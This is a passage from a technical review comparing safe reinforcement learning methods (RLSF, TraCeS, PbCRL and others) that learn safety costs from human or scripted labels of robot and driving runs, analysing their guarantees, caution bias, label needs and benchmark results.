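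To find what the surrogate teaches, take a step that appears $n_s$ times in safe segments and $n_u$ times in unsafe ones. It contributes $-n_s\log p-n_u\log(1-p)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_u},$$

the share of the step's appearances that fall in safe segments. RLSF then turns this into a learned cost of 1 if $p$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Running a red light never appears in a safe segment, so it gets $p=0$ and a cost of 1, as it should. But suppose a harmless overtake appears 10 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, because the drivers who overtake most are also the ones who run red lights. Its $p$ is 0.25, and RLSF marks it unsafe.

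SafeMIL with very large bags follows a similar rule, but it compares how often a step occurs *per run*. RLSF compares raw counts, so its costs depend on the balance of safe and unsafe labels. If cruising is equally common in safe and unsafe segments of the same length, its $p$ is the share of segments that are safe. When 60% of the labelled segments are unsafe, cruising gets a $p$ of 0.4 and a cost of 1.

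Longer segments make this more likely. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all steps are unsafe and occur at random. A harmless step lands in a safe segment only if the other $k-1$ steps are harmless too, so its $p$ is $(1-q)^{k-1}$. A policy with 40 unsafe steps per 1,000 would exactly meet the limit that Chirra and colleagues set for their Goal tasks. With $q=0.04$, $p$ drops below one half once segments reach 18 steps, and every harmless step then gets a cost of 1. Real violations come in clusters, which would allow somewhat longer segments. Labels on whole runs would still be nearly useless, because almost every run of an acceptable policy would contain an unsafe step. Whole-run labels make more sense with a limit of zero, since a policy that meets it produces runs that the evaluator calls safe.

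### Safe under the learned cost, safe under the true cost

RLSF's errors in the overtaking example are all on the cautious side, and Chirra and colleagues turn this into a guarantee: any policy that is safe under the ideal learned cost is also safe under the true cost. Assume for simplicity that the true cost of every step is 0 or 1. With perfect labels, a dangerous step never appears in a safe segment, so its learned cost is 1, the same as its true cost. A harmless step has a true cost of 0 and a learned cost of 0 or 1. The learned cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost on every step, and the same holds for the totals:

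$$J_{\hat c}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\text{expected discounted number of harmless steps marked unsafe}\ \ge 0.$$

If a policy's average run contains 20 dangerous steps and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe, its learned cost is 35 without discounting. Both the learned cost and the true cost of 20 are within a limit of 40.

SafeMIL and OSIL have no cost limit, so they offer no comparable guarantee. RLSF's guarantee does not imply that a useful policy exists within the limit, because it would also hold if the learned cost were 1 for every step. It also requires true costs of at most 1. If a crash counts 100 times as much as a scrape, a learned cost of 1 for each no longer bounds the true cost.

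The guarantee holds with imperfect labels as long as every dangerous step appears more often in segments labelled unsafe than in segments labelled safe. If an evaluator misses one violation in five at random, running a red light has a $p$ of about 0.2 and still gets a cost of 1. False alarms only raise the learned cost. Always missing the same kind of violation is more dangerous. If an evaluator never objects to tailgating, every drive in which nothing else goes wrong is labelled safe, and if most tailgating happens in such drives, tailgating gets a cost of 0.

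In the slides for their NeurIPS presentation, Chirra and colleagues state a different assumption, that every harmless step is labelled "safe" at least once. They note that only segments of length 1 guarantee this. But one safe label is not enough when the threshold is one half. The overtake got ten and still ended up with a cost of 1. In the red-light example from the start, a single safe drive was enough to clear overtaking, but under RLSF's threshold one safe label no longer counts as proof. This also prevents one careless label from clearing a dangerous step, which is probably a sensible trade when people do the labelling.

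The guarantee also assumes that every possible step appears in the feedback, because the formula for $p$ is undefined for a step that doesn't. This is impossible when positions and speeds are continuous, so the network has to classify new steps by their similarity to old ones. If it classifies a dangerous step as safe, the guarantee fails for any policy that takes that step.

Online learning can correct a cost estimate that is too low, because a policy that exploits it will produce runs containing the dangerous step, which the evaluator can then label. This is harmless in a simulator but would put people at risk on a real road. An estimate that is too high tends to persist, because a policy that avoids the step never produces the runs that would show the error. Chirra and colleagues use this asymmetry to help explain an experiment in which policies became too cautious after the store of past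 feedback was shrunk to 100,000 steps, about two rounds' worth. They suspect that the network forgot some of the earlier feedback and the policies then avoided the places where it could have relearned it.

### Choosing runs to label

An agent in training produces tens of thousands of runs, far too many for a person to watch. RLSF shows the evaluator only runs that are new enough. It calls a state novel if no similar state has appeared in the feedback so far, and a run novel if it contains at least $e$ novel states, where the designer chooses $e$. After every round, the evaluator gets all the novel runs and none of the others. (The paper's pseudocode prints the condition for a novel state the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

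Continuous states almost never recur exactly, so RLSF groups similar states using SimHash, which multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. With a matrix of $n$ rows, each state gets a code of $n$ plus or minus signs, and states that point in similar directions tend to get the same code. RLSF then counts how often each code has occurred. A larger $n$ divides the states more finely, so more of them count as novel.

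The reasoning is that a network makes most of its mistakes on states it has not seen, and Chirra and colleagues found its predictions less accurate on novel runs. The number of queries also falls as the agent runs out of new states to visit, so nobody has to set a budget in advance. In one comparison with three random seeds, novelty sampling queried about 1,950 runs on average, while the competing schemes had a budget of 2,000. It did better than choosing runs at random or choosing those on which the network was least certain, whether those schemes spread their queries evenly over training or concentrated them early.

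Novelty is an imperfect criterion for choosing what to label. The guarantee requires coverage of state-action pairs, but RLSF counts only states, because counting pairs made performance worse. If a driver who has always stopped at a certain light accelerates there one day, the state still counts as familiar. Novelty also doesn't help correct the cost of a step like the overtake, which has already been seen 40 times. More labels from safe drives would help, but RLSF requests them only if the drives contain enough new states.

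### Using a known limit

After updating the classifier, RLSF assigns a learned cost of 0 or 1 to every step of the latest runs. It then updates the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the learned cost in place of the true one.

This works because the learned cost has a definite scale, which Bradley-Terry comparisons do not provide. Each unit of cost is one step that the classifier labels unsafe, so, ignoring discounting, a limit of 40 allows an average of 40 such steps per run. The drawback is that somebody has to know the limit and judge segments as safe or unsafe, not just compare them.

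### Results with run labels and step labels

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven simulated robot tasks, using a script instead of people to label the data from the true cost. Seven tasks had a cost limit of zero, and each label covered a whole run. In the other four, the Goal and Push tasks, the robot has to reach a target or push a block to one without hitting obstacles. These tasks had a limit of 40 or 35, and each label covered a single step.

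In the table, "true cost" means PPO-Lagrangian trained with the simulator's own cost. Violations are the percentage of unsafe steps on the first seven tasks and the total cost per run on the last four. The number of labels is calculated from the segment length and the average number of runs the script judged.

| Task | Steps per label | Labels | Reward, RLSF | Reward, true cost | Violations, RLSF | Violations, true cost |
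|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Biased Pendulum | 1,000 | 3,939 | 721 | 717 | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 1,000 | 647 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,113 | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,925 | 1,409 | 1,705 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
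| Point Goal | 1 | 7.9 million | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 (limit 40) | 34.2 |
| Car Goal | 1 | 3.9 million | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 (limit 40) | 41.7 |
| Point Push | 1 | 6.4 million | 2.7 | 6.0 | 30.5 (limit 35) | 26.1 |
| Car Push | 1 | 3.4 million | 1.5 | 3.1 | 27.7 (limit 35) | 20.5 |

RLSF's figures are averages over six random seeds, but those for the true cost come from the single best run, which puts RLSF at a disadvantage in the comparison. Chirra and colleagues say that RLSF reaches about 80% of the best run's reward on seven tasks. By the published figures, it reaches 80% on six and 76% on HalfCheetah. RLSF also did clearly better overall than two methods that learn from good and bad runs without estimating a cost for each step, even though those methods had a label for every run.

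The evidence for learning from trajectory labels comes from the seven tasks at the top, and it is good. On Walker2d, training on about 4,200 labels of whole runs produced a policy with 94% of the reward and one unsafe step in 2,000. Safety was worst on Point Circle, where a violation rate of 1.9% means nine or ten unsafe steps per run and the limit allows none. Either the conditions of the guarantee did not hold, or the policy also exceeded the limit on the learned cost because PPO-Lagrangian did not fully enforce it.

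However, the cost in all seven tasks is simple enough to describe with a single threshold on a single measurement. In Circle, a step is unsafe when the robot is more than 0.7 from the centre line. In Blocked Swimmer and Biased Pendulum, a step is unsafe on the wrong side of a fixed point, and in the other three, above a certain speed. OSIL's learned cost also did best on rules of this kind.

The Goal and Push experiments used segments of length 1, so their results are not evidence about learning from trajectory labels. Each bag contains one instance, the surrogate loss is identical to the likelihood loss, and the task becomes ordinary supervised learning from step labels, with no credit assignment problem. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on step labels as a limitation. They used step labels because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly, which makes it hard to tell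 from a long segment what went wrong.

At one label per second, the 7.9 million labels for Point Goal would take about 2,200 hours. A slow program could run that long, but a human evaluator could not supply that many labels.

RLSF also used step labels in three driving scenarios: changing lanes, getting past a blocked road and overtaking on a two-lane highway with oncoming traffic. The cost there depends on speed, position and distance to other cars, which makes it the most realistic one in the paper. RLSF violated safety about as rarely as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and much less often than plain PPO. Longer segments could not be used because an untrained driver was so dangerous that the script would have labelled every one unsafe. With no safe segments, $p$ is 0 for every step, which is the extreme case of the balance problem.

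### Moving the cost to another robot

Ray and colleagues conjectured that a learned cost would transfer more easily than a learned reward. Chirra and colleagues tested part of this by learning a cost with the simple Point robot and reusing it, without further labels, to train the four-legged Doggo. They gave the cost network only the readings from sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles, which both robots have, and left out the robot's own speed and acceleration.

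On Circle, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 and violated safety on 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true one. On Goal, where the cost limit was 40, the transferred cost led to a reward of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 for the true one. The transferred cost gave somewhat safer policies with somewhat less reward, which is expected if it overestimates danger, but with three seeds the differences are uncertain.

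The experiment changes the robot but not the task, and it does not compare the cost with a learned reward, so most of the conjecture remains untested. Only the Circle cost came from labels on whole runs. Even with the true cost, Doggo also made little progress on Goal compared with Point, whose best reward there was 26.2. A robot that makes little progress meets fewer situations where a transferred cost could be wrong.

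### How much caution the labels add

Plots of learned cost against true cost show the overestimation. On Point Goal, where every step had its own label, the two agree closely once there is enough data. On Point Circle, where each run had one label, the learned cost is slightly too high. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments on Point Goal, the overestimate was much larger than on Point Circle, and performance dropped sharply.

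A later test by a separate group suggests that RLSF can be far too cautious. Li and colleagues trained it on their own version of Goal, where it earned a reward of 5.78 with a cost of 8.20, under a limit of 20. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost earned 23.50. On Button, which was harder, RLSF earned −2.01 compared with 8.96 and used barely a tenth of its allowed cost. On three speed-limit tasks, it earned about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. Li and colleagues attribute the excessive caution to overestimated costs from segment labels. The results fit that explanation, since RLSF lost the most reward where violations are brief and a segment contains many safe steps. They may not have tested quite the same method, however, because they describe RLSF as using a Bradley-Terry model, which the original does not. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, also found RLSF far below its limit on a Circle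 task, with a cost of 1.6 where 25 was allowed, though their labels followed a different rule.

Chirra and colleagues propose raising the cost limit to compensate for the overestimate. If the learned cost counts 30 harmless steps per run as unsafe, adding a bonus of 30 to the limit cancels the error. They tried several bonuses on Car Circle, where the overestimate was among the largest, and larger bonuses gave better results. But the size of the overestimate is unknown in practice, and if the bonus exceeds it, the guarantee no longer holds.

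The overestimate also depends on which steps a policy takes, so better tuning would not remove the problem. Suppose the true limit is 0 and the designer raises it to 30 to allow for 30 harmless overtakes per run. A policy that never overtakes but runs 30 red lights has the same learned cost, so it also meets the raised limit. PPO-Lagrangian will select whichever of the two policies earns more reward.

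## TraCeS: learning when neither the cost nor the limit is known

RLSF needs the designer to supply a cost limit, which is often impossible. Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. A sensor can measure the time spent outside the lane, but the acceptable amount depends on the speed, the weather and the reason for the manoeuvre. Someone who watches the drive can still judge whether it stayed within acceptable bounds. TraCeS, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, learns from such judgements alone, so the designer specifies neither the cost nor the limit. Like RLSF, it learns online and passes its learned cost to PPO-Lagrangian.

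### Has this run broken the limit yet?

The evaluator looks at a prefix, which is the part of a run from its start up to some step $t$, and labels it 1 if it hasn't broken the limit yet and 0 if it has. Low and colleagues assume that a violation can't be undone, so once a prefix is labelled 0, every longer prefix of the same run is too. This holds for collisions and for any running total of nonnegative costs, but not for a rule about average speed, because a driver can bring the average back down.

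In the simulated experiments, a script labelled each run using the true cost, which is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and a limit of 25 per run. A run therefore becomes unacceptable at its 26th unsafe step, whereas under RLSF's labelling rule one unsafe step is enough.

These labels are more informative than a single label per run. In the main experiments, labelled runs in the longer tasks have a label every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps has 50 labels. An evaluator would only need to identify the first checkpoint after the violation, because it determines all the other labels. This narrows the time of the violation down to 20 steps, and SafeMIL and OSIL have no comparable information about timing.

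### A probability that can only fall

Let $P_t$ be the estimated probability that a run has not broken the limit by step $t$. For a run of $T$ steps, we can write the final probability as a chain of ratios:

$$P_{T-1} = P_0\cdot\frac{P_1}{P_0}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_1}\cdots\frac{P_{T-1}}{P_{T-2}} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} f_t,$$

where $f_0=P_0$ and $f_t=P_t/P_{t-1}$ for later steps. Everything between the first and last terms cancels. Because a violation can't be undone, $P_t$ never rises, so every factor lies between 0 and 1. Each factor is the probability of getting through step $t$ without breaking the limit, given that the run had not broken it before. The learned cost of the step is $\hat c_t=-\log f_t$. Here is an invented drive of four steps:

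| Step | $P_t$ | Factor $f_t$ | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Brake | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Run red light | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Cruise | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The costs add up to 1.24, which is $-\log 0.29$ apart from rounding. Cruising after the red light has a cost near zero because it barely changes the probability, even though the drive has probably broken the limit by then.

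This is product pooling, as in RLSF, except that a factor in TraCeS can depend on the whole run so far. This dependence is necessary when the limit is 25 unsafe steps. Suppose every unsafe step had the same factor $q$ and every harmless step had a factor of 1. A run with 25 unsafe steps is acceptable, so its score $q^{25}$ should be high, say at least 0.9. But then a run with 26 unsafe steps, which is unacceptable, would score at least 0.896. With memory, the network can give the first 25 unsafe steps factors near 1 and the 26th a factor near 0.

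The factors that fit the labels best would therefore assign all the cost to the step that crosses the limit, and none to the 25 steps that used up the allowance. Training with this cost can still make a policy safe, because the policy can learn that each unsafe step brings it closer to crossing the limit. But the cost doesn't measure how dangerous each step is in itself.

### The estimator and its training

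The network that produces the factors is recurrent: it reads a run one step at a time and carries a summary $h_t$ of what it has read. An encoder combines $h_t$ with the current state and action to produce the next summary, $h_{t+1}$. A decoder then compares the two summaries and outputs the parameters $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ of a log-normal distribution, which is the distribution of $e^x$ when $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The network draws the step's cost $\hat c_t$ from this distribution.

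A log-normal number is always positive, so the factor $e^{-\hat c_t}$ lies between 0 and 1, as the derivation requires. With $\mu_t=-5$, the median cost is 0.007 and the factor is 0.993. With $\mu_t=0$, the median cost is 1 and the factor is 0.37. Low and colleagues cap the cost of each step at 7 for numerical stability.

Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Let $S$ be the total learned cost of a prefix, so that its estimated probability of being acceptable is $e^{-S}$. The loss is

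$$S\ \text{ if not yet broken}, \qquad -\log\big(1-e^{-S}\big)\ \text{ if broken}.$$

Chirra and colleagues gave up on using this likelihood in RLSF because its gradients vanished or exploded on whole runs. TraCeS makes it easier to optimize by computing it from sums of logarithms and training on short prefixes as well as long ones.

The loss depends only on the total cost, so one label changes the cost of every step in its prefix by the same amount, apart from the effects of the shared network. Differences between labels separate the steps. Suppose a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, and the network currently gives the longer prefix a probability of 0.5 of being acceptable. The derivative of the loss with respect to each step's cost is then 1 for the short prefix and −1 for the long one. These cancel for the first 20 steps, so only the costs of steps 21 to 40 rise. If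 the evaluator had labelled only the end of the run, the costs of all 40 steps would have risen together, and the network would have to separate the steps by comparing this run with others.

Because the cost depends on the summary $h_t$, Low and colleagues also give the summary to the policy and to the critic that predicts future cost. Without it, the policy would have no information about how much of the allowance had been used. The extra computation added about 4% to the time taken on the two tasks they measured.

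### From an acceptance rate to a cost limit

Because the cost limit is unknown, the designer in TraCeS instead sets a minimum share $d$ of runs that must be acceptable ($d=0.9$ in the experiments). The designer can choose $d$ without knowing the cost's scale. Requiring a minimum share also prevents a policy from offsetting a few terrible runs with many good ones, as it could under a limit on average cost.

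If the estimator is accurate, the average of its scores $P_{T-1}$ over the policy's runs is close to the share of acceptable runs, and the requirement becomes $\mathbb{E}[P_{T-1}]\ge d$. PPO-Lagrangian can't use this directly, because it needs a cost that adds up over steps and the score is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the logarithm has to go inside the average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

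$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[P_{T-1}\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{T-1}\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat c_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\log d$, so is the left. It is therefore enough to require

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat c_t\Big]\le -\log d,$$

which is an ordinary CMDP constraint with a limit of 0.105 for $d=0.9$.

This constraint can be much stricter than the one the designer asked for. Suppose 95% of a policy's runs score 1 and the other 5% score 0.001. The average score is 0.95, which is above 0.9. But each bad run has a learned cost of 6.9, so the average cost is $0.05\times 6.9=0.345$, more than three times the limit. The policy would meet the limit only if no more than 1.5% of its runs were this bad, so a designer who asked for 90% would in effect be asking for 98.5%.

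The labels do little to determine how strict the constraint is. It becomes stricter as the network grows more confident about violations. If the bad runs scored one in a million instead of one in a thousand, their cost would double to 13.8, and only 0.8% of the policy's runs could be bad. Yet the training loss on a bad run would only fall from 0.001 to almost 0.

Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality is at most the variance of the scores divided by $2\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest possible score. In the example, the gap is 0.29 and the bound is about 24,000. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, but expect the gap to shrink as the estimator becomes more stable and the variance falls. Even a perfect estimator would not remove the variance for a policy with 95% acceptable runs, because the scores would still be split between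 1 and 0. The variance approaches zero only when nearly all or nearly none of the runs are acceptable.

An overly strict limit reduces reward but is safe if the scores are right. Discounting could instead let unsafe policies pass. Low and colleagues allow a discount for tasks without a fixed end, and with $\gamma=0.99$ a cost of 7 at step 500 counts as 0.046. A policy that broke the limit at that point in every run would still be within 0.105.

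They also varied $d$ on four tasks. Relaxing it from 0.99 to 0.8 had little effect except on Hopper, where the average true cost rose from 18.0 to 26.7. At 0.5, average costs ranged from 27 to 49, above the hidden limit of 25 on every task.

### Choosing runs to label

The policy changes during training, so the estimator needs new labels for the runs that the policy now produces. TraCeS uses the spread of the log-normal distributions to decide which runs are worth a label. It ranks them by their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a run's total cost divided by its mean:

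$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}(\hat c_t)}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\hat c_t]}.$$

The variances add because the network draws each step's cost independently after processing the run. A run with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5, while one with a cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a CV of 0.1. TraCeS would choose the first run, even though its cost is less uncertain in absolute terms. This seems sensible because missing a violation in a run that looks safe is the more dangerous mistake. But the network also produces the standard deviation, so TraCeS will not select an unfamiliar run if the network predicts the wrong cost with a small standard deviation relative to that cost.

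With 1,000 labelled runs per task, selection by CV kept the average true cost within 25 on all twelve tasks tested. Random selection did so on ten, but the average cost was 31.1 on Hopper and 30.8 on BallRun, where a ball has to roll quickly down an avenue.

### Results against a hidden limit of 25

The main comparison covers four Circle tasks and four speed-limit tasks. PPO-Lagrangian received the true cost and the limit, while RLSF received only the limit. Low and colleagues also built C-T, a simpler baseline that works under the same conditions as TraCeS. It learns a cost for each step without memory of earlier steps, adds the costs up and compares the total with a learned threshold. They trained each method with eight random seeds and tested each policy on 100 runs. The table gives the average true cost per run, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

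| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | C-T | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 21.5 (7.2) | 1.6 (2.2) | 25.3 (15.9) | 16.2 (7.2) |
| PointCircle2 | 29.1 (6.0) | 2.6 (4.5) | 22.7 (13.5) | 19.8 (9.5) |
| CarCircle1 | 23.5 (5.9) | 33.8 (41.7) | 28.2 (11.7) | 11.3 (8.0) |
| CarCircle2 | 28.3 (5.2) | 20.2 (17.0) | 44.0 (24.0) | 11.9 (10.0) |
| Ant | 14.4 (6.8) | 5.8 (2.6) | 20.3 (4.1) | 19.5 (5.3) |
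| HalfCheetah | 2.1 (1.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 99.7 (74.5) | 22.4 (5.3) |
| Hopper | 29.1 (36.2) | 20.4 (44.2) | 284.2 (289.2) | 17.1 (4.7) |
| Walker2d | 10.3 (5.5) | 0.3 (0.3) | 16.7 (9.1) | 24.1 (3.9) |

TraCeS was the only method to keep its average cost within the limit of 25 on all eight tasks, even though it was never given the limit. It also stayed within the limit on four further tasks. When Low and colleagues raised the hidden limit to 50 on four tasks, the average costs rose to between 39 and 50, so the policies were responding to the labels.

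Some failures don't show in the averages. On Walker2d, the mean is 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 over eight seeds, so at least one seed must have exceeded 25. TraCeS trains for a share of acceptable runs, but the results for the simulated tasks don't include that share. A policy with a cost of 5 in 80% of its runs and 100 in the rest would average 24 and count as a success in this table, but its share of acceptable runs would fall short of $d=0.9$.

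The next table gives the average reward and the number of runs labelled during policy training.

| Task | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward, RLSF | Reward, TraCeS | Labelled runs, RLSF | Labelled runs, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 7,601 | 4,341 |
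| Ant | 3,313 | 2,221 | 2,885 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2,469 | 2,373 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 1,578 | 1,611 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 2,798 | 2,211 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

On the Circle tasks, TraCeS earned at least 93% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, it earned between 79% and 87%. Excessive caution can't fully explain this gap, because on HalfCheetah PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward with a true cost of 2.1, compared with 22.4 for TraCeS. The learned cost must have discouraged some harmless behaviour while allowing some unsafe behaviour. RLSF earned more reward at a lower cost than TraCeS on Walker2d, though it was given the limit and used almost three times as many labelled runs.

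RLSF's other results are erratic, with costs ranging from 1.6 on PointCircle1 to 33.8 on CarCircle1. The standard deviation of 41.7 on CarCircle1 means that some seeds were far above the limit. Both problems may arise because RLSF received the same kind of labels as TraCeS, not the kind Chirra and colleagues designed it for. If a run breaks the limit at step 200 of 500, all its later labels are "broken", even if the robot does nothing wrong from then on, and RLSF would learn that harmless steps are unsafe. The 25 unsafe steps that used up the allowance may also lie in stretches labelled acceptable, and RLSF would learn that they are safe. Its guarantee doesn't cover labels of this kind.

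The label counts also leave out the data used before policy training. Low and colleagues first trained both the TraCeS estimator and RLSF's cost network on labelled recordings from DSRL, which gave the TraCeS estimator an accuracy of 89% to 97% on unseen labels. In the instructions for their code, they recommend this step for reproducing the results, but it does not appear to be essential. TraCeS still kept the average cost within 25 on all four tasks tested when it started from an untrained estimator, though with somewhat less reward.

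### Why a learned total can be too low

C-T stayed within the limit on only three of the eight tasks in the main comparison. With 1,000 labelled runs each, C-T succeeded on two of twelve tasks and TraCeS on all twelve. Low and colleagues suspect that C-T does poorly because adding the same amount to the total cost and the threshold doesn't change its predictions. But when runs have equal length and costs aren't discounted, this shift doesn't change the constraint either, so it can't explain C-T's cost of 284 on Hopper.

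A likelier cause is that a label shows only whether a run exceeded the limit, not by how much. Runs with 26 and 500 unsafe steps have the same final label, so the labels do little to make C-T give the second a much higher total. C-T then constrains the average of these estimated totals, which can look acceptable while the true average is far too high. TraCeS instead constrains the share of acceptable runs, which can be estimated more directly from the labels.

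Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a similar model and tried to correct it. Their method, PbCRL, also works without a known cost or limit, but it uses comparisons between runs as well as yes-or-no labels. It fixes the limit at 0 and lets the total learned cost $C(\tau)$ be negative for safe runs. The modelled probability that a run is unsafe is normally $1/(1+e^{-C(\tau)})$. For runs labelled unsafe, PbCRL replaces $C(\tau)$ with $C(\tau)-\delta$, so the total must be $\delta$ higher to give the same loss. With $\delta=1$, an unsafe run with a total of 1 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, and training raises its cost further.

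On three navigation tasks with true limits of 20, 35 and 40, PbCRL had average costs of 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. A competing method that learns its cost with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model averaged 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8. The correction may not explain the whole difference, because PbCRL also has a loss term that encourages variation in the learned costs. Li and colleagues adjust $\delta$ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share among newly labelled runs.

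### Does the cost fall on the right steps?

Low and colleagues checked in two ways how the estimator distributes cost across steps. Steps whose true cost was 0 had a lower average learned cost than the run as a whole. The researchers also measured the learned cost in five-step windows around the moment when the true total crossed 25. On Walker2d, Ant, BallRun and CarRun, it was above the run's average near the crossing.

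The second check is easier to pass than it seems. The step that crosses the limit is always unsafe, so even the true cost, which treats every unsafe step alike, would be high there. If a tenth of a run's steps are unsafe, the average true cost in a five-step window containing the crossing is at least twice the run's average. The training labels also already gave the crossing's location to within 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task.

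The checks do not show what costs TraCeS assigns to the unsafe steps before a trajectory crosses the limit. If those costs are low, the estimator has learned the labelling rule correctly but is of little use to someone who wants a list of the dangerous moments in a run. Comparing the costs of the 5th, 15th and 26th unsafe steps would settle this.

### Fewer labels, wrong labels and a human evaluator

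When each run has only one label, given at the end, TraCeS has the same credit assignment problem as the methods that learn from whole trajectories. Low and colleagues tested this setting with 5,000 labelled runs on each of four tasks. The average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation was 51.6. TraCeS can learn from final labels alone, but on this evidence, reliably on only some tasks.

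Spacing the checkpoints more widely gave mixed results. With 1,000 labelled runs, moving from a label every 20 steps to one every 100 made no difference to safety on Ant and raised the reward. On Hopper, the cost rose from 18.0 to 26.3. On Walker2d, it rose from 22.6 to 28.0 and the reward fell by a sixth. Low and colleagues suggest that fast walking in Walker2d is close to the speed limit, so small errors in the learned cost matter more.

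They also flipped a share of the labels at random. On Hopper, the cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with only 5% of the labels wrong, more than a third above the limit, and to 49.0 with 20% wrong. Their statement that the cost stays near or below the limit in all tasks with up to 10% of the labels wrong is therefore too favourable. The other three tasks were less affected, though AntRun lost over a third of its reward at 20%. Random flips are also a mild form of error, because many of them produce impossible sequences, such as a run that is labelled as breaking the limit and then as acceptable 20 steps later. The labels of an evaluator who consistently overlooks one kind of danger would not contain such sequences.

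In one experiment, a human evaluator assessed runs of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot whose only task was to stay upright for 150 steps. The evaluator labelled 100 runs for each of three seeds, then judged ten test runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs (66.7%) with TraCeS, 15 (50.0%) with RLSF and 10 (33.3%) with C-T. A difference of five runs could easily be due to chance. The robot also received no reward, so the experiment doesn't show how TraCeS balances human safety labels against a task reward.

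### Learning the cost without new queries

Low and colleagues list several ways TraCeS can fail. The policy violates the limit during training, before the estimator has learned what to avoid. The Lagrange multiplier can be sensitive to its starting value and step size. Evaluators may also change their standards over time, whereas the method assumes the labelling rule stays reasonably constant.

Violations during training are a serious problem outside a simulator, and the need for an evaluator throughout training is another obstacle. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, avoid both by working with a fixed dataset. Their evaluator cuts off each recorded run at its first unsafe step and leaves runs with no unsafe step at full length. A recurrent network then predicts from each prefix whether the run will end in a stop,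 and the cost of a step is the *change* in this prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when a car pulls out, that step has a cost of 0.5. Any remaining error is added to the cost of the last step, so the costs of a run always add up to its label.

Gelo and colleagues prove that, because the totals match, the new costs allow exactly the same policies as the original labels. The proof holds no matter how poor the predictions are, so it doesn't show that the costs are assigned to the right steps. In a highway simulator and a robot-arm task, the method cut violations roughly fivefold without a significant loss of reward. Gelo and colleagues caution that the network finds risky situations by association and may not identify the actions that cause the harm.

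Using differences instead of ratios would also remove the Jensen gap in TraCeS. If the cost of a step were $P_{t-1}-P_t$, with a starting value of 1, a run's costs would add up to $1-P_{T-1}$, the estimated probability that the run is unacceptable. Limiting the average total to $1-d$ would then be equivalent to requiring $\mathbb{E}[P_{T-1}]\ge d$. In the example with 5% of runs scoring 0.001, the average total is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1, so the policy passes, as it should. Low and colleagues do not test this version.

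## When the value of a step depends on earlier steps

SafeMIL, OSIL and RLSF learn a cost that depends only on the current state and action. The recurrent estimator in TraCeS also uses the earlier part of the run, because it must track how much of an allowance is left. Early and colleagues studied the general problem in 2022, in the paper that explicitly mapped trajectories to bags and steps to instances. They learned rewards instead of safety costs, and each trajectory was labelled with its total reward, or return, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Their results still matter for safety because a step's danger, like its reward, can depend on earlier steps.

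### A treasure that pays only with a key

In the Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the state is just its position. One zone contains a key and another treasure. A step in the treasure zone earns 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone, and 0 otherwise.

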